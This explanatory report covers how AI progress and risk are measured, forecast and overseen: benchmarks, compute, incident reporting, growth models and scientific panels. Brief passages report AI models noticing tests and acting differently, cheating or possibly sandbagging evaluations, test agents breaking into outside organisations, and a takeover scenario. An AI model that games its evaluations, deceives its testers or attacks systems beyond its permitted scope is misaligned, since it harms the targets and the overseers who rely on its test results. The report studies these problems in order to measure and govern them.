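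*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which stands for the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. Without such a unit, whether progress looks exponential depends as much on the choice of measure as on the AI systems. That seems right, but METR's time-horizon chart still has some value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for people's failed attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

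Money may be a steadier unit than hours for measuring AI systems. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six AI models ranged from zero to $3,300, so people were more cost-effective than all six on larger budgets. The $2,500 figure is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR stresses that it is uncertain.

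### Joining tests that wear out

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, deals with the ceiling differently. Its Capabilities Index joins dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), some easy and some hard, in the way that oceanographers join successive satellites. Its basic assumption is that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

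Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has 150, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 130 scores 73% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. At 150 the scores are 95% and 50%, and at 170 they are 99% and 88%. Above 150 the easy test barely separates models, but the hard one still does. Models that took both tests while neither was at its limit make it possible to put the two on the same scale. If the old test saturates before any model has a usable score on the new one, there are no such models to connect them.

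The equation depends only on the difference between C and D, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On this scale the best model's score rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 150 in August 2025, or about 10 points a year, and then to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Sixteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The two measures are only partly independent, because both rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark. New benchmarks can also change the scores of old models, so scores from different dates are best compared within one edition of the index.

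### Counting computing power

The unit of computing power causes no such trouble. Training a language model takes about

6 × parameters × training tokens

arithmetic operations. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 120 times as many. Legislators like a number they can write into law. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law covers developers of models above 10²⁶.

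Many companies no longer publish the figures the formula needs. Analysts then multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, and the result can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. They can use satellite pictures of data centres to check independently how much hardware exists, but not what it is doing.

Measuring AI by computing power is like measuring pollution by the coal a country burns when the smoke from each tonne varies. Better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. A regulator who tracked only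 computing power would have missed the change.

### Who runs the instruments

The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, comes closest to a national weather service for AI. It tests leading models, often before release, for skills such as hacking and for weaknesses in their safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that the best models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It often withholds the names of models and the details of tasks, partly because some of this information would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate its trends as they can METR's. METR publishes its results and analysis code, though it keeps many of its tasks private.

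METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropy, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. This is far better than having the Ethyl Corporation pay for research on lead, as it once did. But philanthropists can withdraw their support, as the agencies that funded Keeling often threatened to do. METR also doesn't promise to cover every model, and after its May 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no time horizon. Companies also decide whether outsiders may test an unreleased model, whereas Keeling never needed an oil company's permission to sample the air.

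### Models that may notice the test

An AI model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs the same infrared light whether or not anybody is measuring it. A model may also find a way to get a full score without doing the task, so METR searches for such cases and has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a figure.

A model that does badly on purpose is harder to catch. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how another AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning. The review made deliberate underperformance look unlikely and found many cases of cheating. This check depends on a model's written reasoning being a fair guide to what it does. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When they suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it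 misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

Pollution control has had a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and clean their exhaust only during them. The deception came to light after American researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where some emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model's test results can mislead in the same way even if nobody at the company intended it. As with cars, the remedy is to measure AI systems in use as well as in the laboratory.

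### Measuring systems at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often its coding agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) finish the company's real research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

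Naam uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. By his calculation, AI systems achieve an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap was predictable, because METR times people who have never seen the code before, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too high. Witkin had already complained in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks were contrived and that its sample of people was small and biased.

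Naam has the better evidence on how able AI systems are at real work. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But the success rate OpenAI reported on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so its data are weak evidence that progress has stalled. The data also come from OpenAI's measurements of its own product, with no outside check.

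### From capability to harm

How much damage people will do with a model depends on its ability to write an attack program, but also on who has access to it, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves. For carbon dioxide, a formula converts parts per million into watts per square metre, and a climate model converts those into degrees. No one can yet convert ten points on Epoch's index into deaths or dollars. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that estimating harm requires tracing the path from a hazard to its effects, and that experts have not agreed on how to do this for AI.

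People measure the harm AI does mostly by counting incidents. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, collects reports that anyone can submit and editors review. The OECD, which ran the first European study of acid rain, has a monitor that searches the world's news automatically. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly do so. In 2025 it proposed a common reporting form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, so that countries could compare their records.

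Both collections depend largely on what journalists notice, and neither has a good measure of total AI use to compare incidents against. If the number of reported incidents triples while use of AI grows fivefold, the rate of reported incidents per use has fallen by 40%. If journalists have also become twice as likely to report an incident, the actual rate has fallen by 70%. Airlines can give accidents per million flights, but no public body knows how many tasks people give to AI systems. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, add that incident databases sort failures by cause and harm but not by remedy, which makes them less useful to a government deciding what to prepare.

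### The duty to report

Laws that require companies to report should catch incidents that journalists miss. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The law requires only that they report "without undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

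California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027 New York will require a report within 72 hours. California defines incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most near misses therefore go unreported, although aviation has learned the most from such events. The state keeps individual reports out of the public record and will publish an anonymised summary each year.

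A break-in in July 2026 shows how much time can pass before such a deadline begins. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If the attack counted as a serious breach under the European code, the first report was due by 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. California's 15 days would have run until 4 August, but since nobody was hurt, the law may not have required a report. OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed accounts of the attack on 26 August, 44 days after it ended.

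Anthropic took longer to discover its own cases. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because the company didn't know it had anything to report. To find the cases sooner, it would have needed better monitoring of its own tests, which reporting laws encourage only indirectly.

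Governments have begun arranging to warn each other about AI incidents. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for such incidents and a wider dialogue, whose next meeting was due by November. A treaty dating from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, requires states to notify potentially affected countries of nuclear accidents, but the AI channel carries no such obligation.

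### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators can find things that a company has missed or would prefer not to report. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

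METR had by then begun an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to staff, training data and unreleased models' test results from 12 August to 29 October. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model made them up to twelve times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

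These figures matter because Anthropic plans stricter security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, a threshold Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). If 80% of the extra progress is due to AI, then AI has sped up research by a factor of about 1.7, just below the threshold. But METR's wider range implies a factor between about 1.2 and 2.6. Even with eleven weeks of access, the evaluators could not measure precisely enough to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Mengesha and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since companies' thresholds differ and nobody can reliably confirm that one has been crossed.

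The public can judge even less, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, METR says, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help other developers go faster, which is a real concern if speed is the danger. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Readers can't properly weigh the economists' account against METR's while the main evidence is missing.

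In 1924 the Ethyl Corporation had the power to approve drafts of the government's reports on its leaded petrol tests. METR had more independence, because it could publish its own conclusion and say openly how much had been removed from the public report. But readers of that report still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which they don't have to do with Keeling's curve.

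## Forecasts and simulations of AI progress and risk, to December 2026

During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated how fast AI had been improving. But a government deciding on a law or a power grid needs to know what AI systems will be able to do years from now. Hardly anyone has tested whether people can forecast that far ahead, because the results take years to arrive.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, with Karvetski and other colleagues, scored decades-old forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Thirteen people had made their forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

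Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast therefore scores 0.01 or 0.81, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Specialists averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons, and the other forecasters averaged 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists had no advantage on borders, where errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

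A further analysis of the data, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that the specialists' lead in forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons widened with time. For pairs of countries in which only one acquired them within 25 years, specialists had given that country the higher probability about 97% of the time, compared with about 89% for non-specialists.

This is evidence of long-range forecasting skill, but from very few cases. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly so that the forecasters had a chance of being right. The abilities of AI systems have changed a great deal within single years, so the study is little evidence that 25-year forecasts of AI would be accurate.

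It also shows why forecasters' records on ordinary questions can't settle who is right about a catastrophe that has never happened. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but if one had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

### From trend lines to growth models

The simplest AI forecast extends a measured trend. If a model has a time horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every four months, later models will reach a working month of 167 hours in about 14 months. If horizons double every seven months, this will take about two years. The calculation is easy to check, but it assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue as before.

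Growth models are meant to represent those drivers, above all the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model tracks computing power, better algorithms and the share of tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) adds an economy and calculates how much of its output is invested in AI, using a structure based on the economic climate models that William Nordhaus pioneered. The model from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in California, focuses on the automation of programming and research judgement.

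Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the mechanism that such models share. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. If A triples, developers need only a third of the computing power to train an equally capable model. With the number of researchers and chips held constant, and with feedback of constant strength, the equation is

growth rate of A = k × A^(E − 1)

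where k is a constant and E is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when A rises by 1%. E has two parts:

E = direct effect of A on discovery + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

The direct effect is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The product in brackets represents the loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make models more capable and those models help find better algorithms.

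Suppose A initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. If E is 0.7, the growth rate halves each time A increases tenfold, so the first tenfold gain takes 3 years, the second 6 and the third 12. If E is exactly 1, every tenfold gain takes 2.1 years. If E is 1.3, the growth rate doubles with each tenfold gain, so the first takes 1.5 years, the second nine months and the third less than five months. In the equation, A would become infinite after about three years. In reality something would run short before then, but a thousandfold gain would have taken under three years, compared with 21 years when E is 0.7.

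In all three cases, A grows at the same rate on the first day. An observer with one year of data would have trouble telling the cases apart, particularly since the numbers of researchers and chips are also growing.

### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition that E exceeds 1 into a product of three quantities that somebody could measure:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

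The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on Epoch's index, where a 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must add at least 1% to research effort, so a full point must add at least about 15%.

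Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI tools gave programmers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% a point. The researchers think the engineers exaggerated, so the true figure is probably lower. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback seems to be strengthening.

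At 9% a point, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6%, so the loop has a strength of about 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as for water vapour in Manabe and Wetherald's column of air, where each degree of warming led to another 0.44 degrees. A feedback of 0.6 eventually multiplies growth from other sources by 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …, or about 2.5. Feedback can therefore more than double the speed of progress without being self-sustaining. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before fits a loop of this kind.

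The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20%, and the last eight had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each recent point would have raised productivity by about 15%, which is the threshold. The return to research is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to 10-fold. An estimate below 3-fold would raise the threshold. The 10-fold estimate, with the same growth in research effort, would lower it to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort has probably grown faster too, since companies now use far more computing power for AI that writes their code, and this would push the threshold back up.

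Even a loop stronger than 1 might stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process perfectly efficient would cut the total computing power needed by half at most. Experiments also need chips, so a limited supply could slow progress even if the researchers were very capable. And AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as speeding up a program, but slowly at work that most of the economy needs.

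### AI 2027 and other forecasts that have come due

Many people find a story easier to think about than the curves a growth model produces. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how AI might automate its own development. They drew on trends, their own models and about 25 role-playing exercises. In the scenario, an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and far more powerful systems follow within months. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

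AI Futures Project checked its own story's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. If everything continued at that pace, the programming milestone would come 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028. That would be a modest error for such an extreme forecast. But the later events in the story depend on feedback that had hardly begun in 2025, so the first year's grade is weak evidence about them.

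The 65% also averages components with very different scores. The degree to which AI speeds up AI research scored only 17%. AI Futures Project explains that it published the scenario before a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and that it has since lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders says this revision accounts for most of the low score. The financial measures scored 80%, which averages the results for companies' valuations and for their revenue, which was ahead of the prediction. The team graded its own work, and another reasonable choice of weights would have given a different total.

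Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, by 2027. A reader's assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), judged three of its main predictions on track, two open and two too early to grade. It judged one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade.

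Panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The superforecasters saw a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 9%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Four questions are a small test, and these were related, so a single underestimate of the general pace of progress would make all the answers wrong. Still, anyone who trusted the superforecasters on AI because of their excellent record in politics would have been badly unprepared for how fast it improved.

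Forecasts have also moved in both directions. In Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of programming several years later than its old model did, and in January 2026 the group had to publish a clarification of how its views had changed. In April 2026 it moved its dates earlier again, partly because time horizons were doubling faster. Estimates of ozone loss also rose and fell as chemists corrected their reaction rates, but they could settle each correction in a laboratory.

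### How far apart forecasts are in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

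In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, expected much earlier dates. They expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028, meaning a single system that passes a form of Turing test, two academic tests and a test on an old video game. They expected the first general AI in October 2032. That system must hold up under two hours of hostile questioning, answer expert-level questions, write programs and assemble a model car.

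Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. They also cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

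These are different events, so some of the dates are compatible. A system could build its successor in 2028 and still be worse than good lawyers or nurse managers for years. Wording also has a large effect. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2047 for machines taking over all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, although the two questions describe nearly the same world. Some of the spread therefore comes from people who don't have a settled view, and a more precise definition can't remove it.

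### Planning without a date

Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should stop trying to rank AI dangers by likelihood. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it were poorly suited to COVID-19 because people without symptoms could spread the new virus. The national assessment behind that list leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

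In their alternative, planners write a wide range of scenarios and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues took four kinds of threat, including loss of control over an AI system and AI-assisted biological attack. They wrote eight scenarios for each threat, one for every combination of three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether somebody intends the harm. They then rated whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

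The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team rated them itself. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. Containing a deployed AI system ranked first when the team counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright. The results are too limited to guide a budget, but the approach suits a subject on which forecasters disagree so widely. It is close to Collingridge's advice, and Croy's objection applies to it too, since somebody must still imagine the scenarios and preparing for all of them costs more than any government will pay.

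### Models of harm

To compare AI with other dangers, a government needs estimates of harm. In 1975 American nuclear regulators estimated the risk of a reactor meltdown, an accident nobody had observed, by breaking it into a chain of smaller failures and giving each a probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't transfer directly to AI. Engineers know how often a valve or a pump fails, but a neural network has no such parts and may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. The paper therefore asks assessors to choose broad probability bands, such as between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, and to write down their reasoning.

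A workshop of 22 experts, whose conclusions Jackson and colleagues published in September 2026, compared two more detailed methods. One follows a particular scenario step by step. Suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 50 times a year, and its four steps succeed with probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%. The whole attack then succeeds 2% of the time, or once a year on average. If each success costs $20 million, the average yearly damage is also $20 million. Experts look at AI test results and judge how far AI would change each figure. If the probabilities rise to 60%, 60%, 60% and 30%, and attempts double, the yearly damage rises to about $130 million, because the modest changes at each step multiply together. In practice the experts give ranges, and a computer draws values from them thousands of times to produce a range for the damage.

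Most such models treat the uncertainties as independent, which can understate the danger. Suppose each of four steps has a success rate that is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If the rates are independent, the average chance of completing all four steps is 6%. If the rates are all the same, because an AI system that is good at one step is good at the others, the average is 21%. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work, because even ten quantities form 45 pairs.

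The other method, a Bayesian network, includes the connections in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. New evidence changes the probabilities throughout the network. For example, analysts might think there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out an attack unaided. A test correctly flags 80% of models that can and wrongly flags 20% of those that can't. If the test flags the model, the chance rises to 31%, which in turn changes the estimated risk for hospitals or banks. But the tables grow quickly, since an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. The standard form also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing defenders and attackers who respond to each other.

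### Testing a model of something that hasn't happened

The workshop found no satisfactory way to validate either kind of model. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not occurred, and the models exist to help prevent them.

Researchers can still test parts of a model. They can give some novices an AI system and compare them with novices who have none, to see whether the difference matches what the experts predicted for that step. Modellers can vary each input to find out which ones change the answer. They can also build several models on different assumptions and compare them, as climate scientists do. Even if two models disagree about the damage in dollars, they may agree on which defence would reduce it most, and that may be all a decision-maker needs. But their agreement is weaker evidence if the models depend on the same few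 experts and benchmarks.

Some modellers now use AI systems in place of scarce human experts. The AI systems' estimates can resemble people's, but nobody has shown that either are accurate, and relying on AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are is questionable. A risk model that covers only a handful of scenarios gives at best a lower bound on the total risk, which can help a government choose between defences but can't justify calling a system safe.

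To estimate how much AI helps attackers, analysts need to know how often attackers would succeed without it. As attackers come to use AI routinely, cases without AI will disappear, much as researchers studying lead could no longer find unexposed people for comparison. Incident records rarely state whether AI was involved, so nobody is keeping this baseline.

### What AI forecasts have instead of physics

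Climate models are based on the laws of radiation. The closest equivalent in AI is the scaling law, the finding that capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training. It has held over many orders of magnitude of computing power. But researchers derived it by fitting curves to data from past models, and no deeper theory implies that it must continue.

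Estimates of algorithmic progress are less well supported, because nobody measures it directly. Analysts usually use a scaling law to work out how much improvement extra computing power should have caused, and attribute the rest to better algorithms, so any error in the scaling law distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues add that many algorithmic improvements seem to pay off mainly in very large models. If computing power stopped growing, much of the algorithmic progress might stop too, and a growth model that treats the two as independent would not account for this.

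Hausfather and colleagues could test old climate projections because the modellers had recorded the forcing they assumed. AI forecasts could be tested the same way if forecasters recorded the growth in compute they assumed. Suppose a forecaster expects Epoch's index to rise by 20 points in a year, assuming that training compute will grow fivefold, but the index rises by 15 points and compute grows 3.5-fold. The forecast was a third too high. Dividing each rise by the natural logarithm of the growth in compute gives 12.4 for the forecast and 12.0 for the outcome. The forecaster was therefore about right on how the index responds to compute, and the error came mostly from overestimating how much compute companies would buy.

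Such a test needs independently measured inputs, such as chips, staff and spending. Analysts couldn't use algorithmic efficiency, because they calculate it from the improvement that the forecast is supposed to predict. Inputs and outcomes would also be harder to separate than for climate, because better AI attracts more investment and does some of the research, whereas warming has no comparable effect on how much coal people burn. AI growth models resemble World3 in having this kind of feedback.

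Forecasts must be clear enough to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague, or concerned quantities that nobody reliably measures any more. A 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion to 6.35 billion by 2000 is easy to check, because countries still count their people. A forecast of an AI benchmark score may be useless after three years if every model gets full marks. A test of forecast accuracy would also have to include all the forecasts from a given period, not just the famous ones, and compare them with a simple extension of the trend.

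The website AI Digest runs an annual survey that collects precise predictions about AI before the results are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses these predictions. The survey looks only a year ahead, but most of the disagreement about AI concerns what happens after that.

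## Scientific panels on AI, from 2023, and whether to copy the IPCC

When forecasts differ by decades, ministers need someone to tell them which parts of the evidence are solid. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the Financial Times that AI needed its own version of the IPCC. Independent experts would regularly tell governments what AI systems could do and what was likely to come next. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted scientists rather than diplomats to run the body, so they left out the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the summaries line by line.

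### Two bodies in three years

The British government commissioned the first such review at its AI safety summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. The reports cover only the most capable general-purpose systems and their risks. About thirty governments nominated advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide on the content. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

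The United Nations took longer to set up a scientific panel. Its members promised one in 2024, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay and the United States voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, became its co-chairs.

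The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its first full report is due in 2027 and will inform a UN conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of unpaid scientists, mostly nominated by governments | About 100 experts under one chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
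| Final say on the text | Governments, for the summaries | The writers | The panel |
| Time per report | About seven years | About one year | One year; three months for the first |
| Company data | Seldom needed | What companies publish or share | What companies publish or share |
| Money | Voluntary payments, mainly from governments | British government | Three governments and a private fund |

Both AI bodies are much faster than the IPCC, and they need to be. The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science appeared about six months after its deadline for new papers. If the time horizons of AI systems double every four months, a report with the same delay would describe systems with about a third of the horizon of the newest ones. The UN panel's benchmark scores were about two months old on publication, and at that rate horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 in that time. By May 2027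 they would have grown more than fivefold since the preliminary report, though the panel can issue short thematic briefs before then.

Getting data from companies is a harder problem. Climate scientists can use public measurements such as Keeling's, but much of the evidence about AI is held by the companies that build it. Neither AI body can force a company to share any of it.

### What the UN panel found

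The central finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 deliberately hard questions, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel also noted that some tests no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and that some models recognise when they are being tested or mislead the testers.

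The panel also found that very few companies and countries control the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Companies developed 91% of that year's notable models. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems.

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but it works poorly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Patients could die if they or their doctors depend on such a tool, even if it performs well in English.

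The panel is most worried about AI agents. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and a growing number of cases in which they did not. Governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding laws, but hardly anyone measures whether these instruments work.

The panel acknowledged that it could not say whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, or how much it helps private groups make biological weapons. On jobs, it cited an American study that found a relative decline of about 15% in employment for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that showed almost no effect. Its mandate excludes military uses, so its account of the dangers leaves out some of the most important ones.

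### Donors, interests and disagreement

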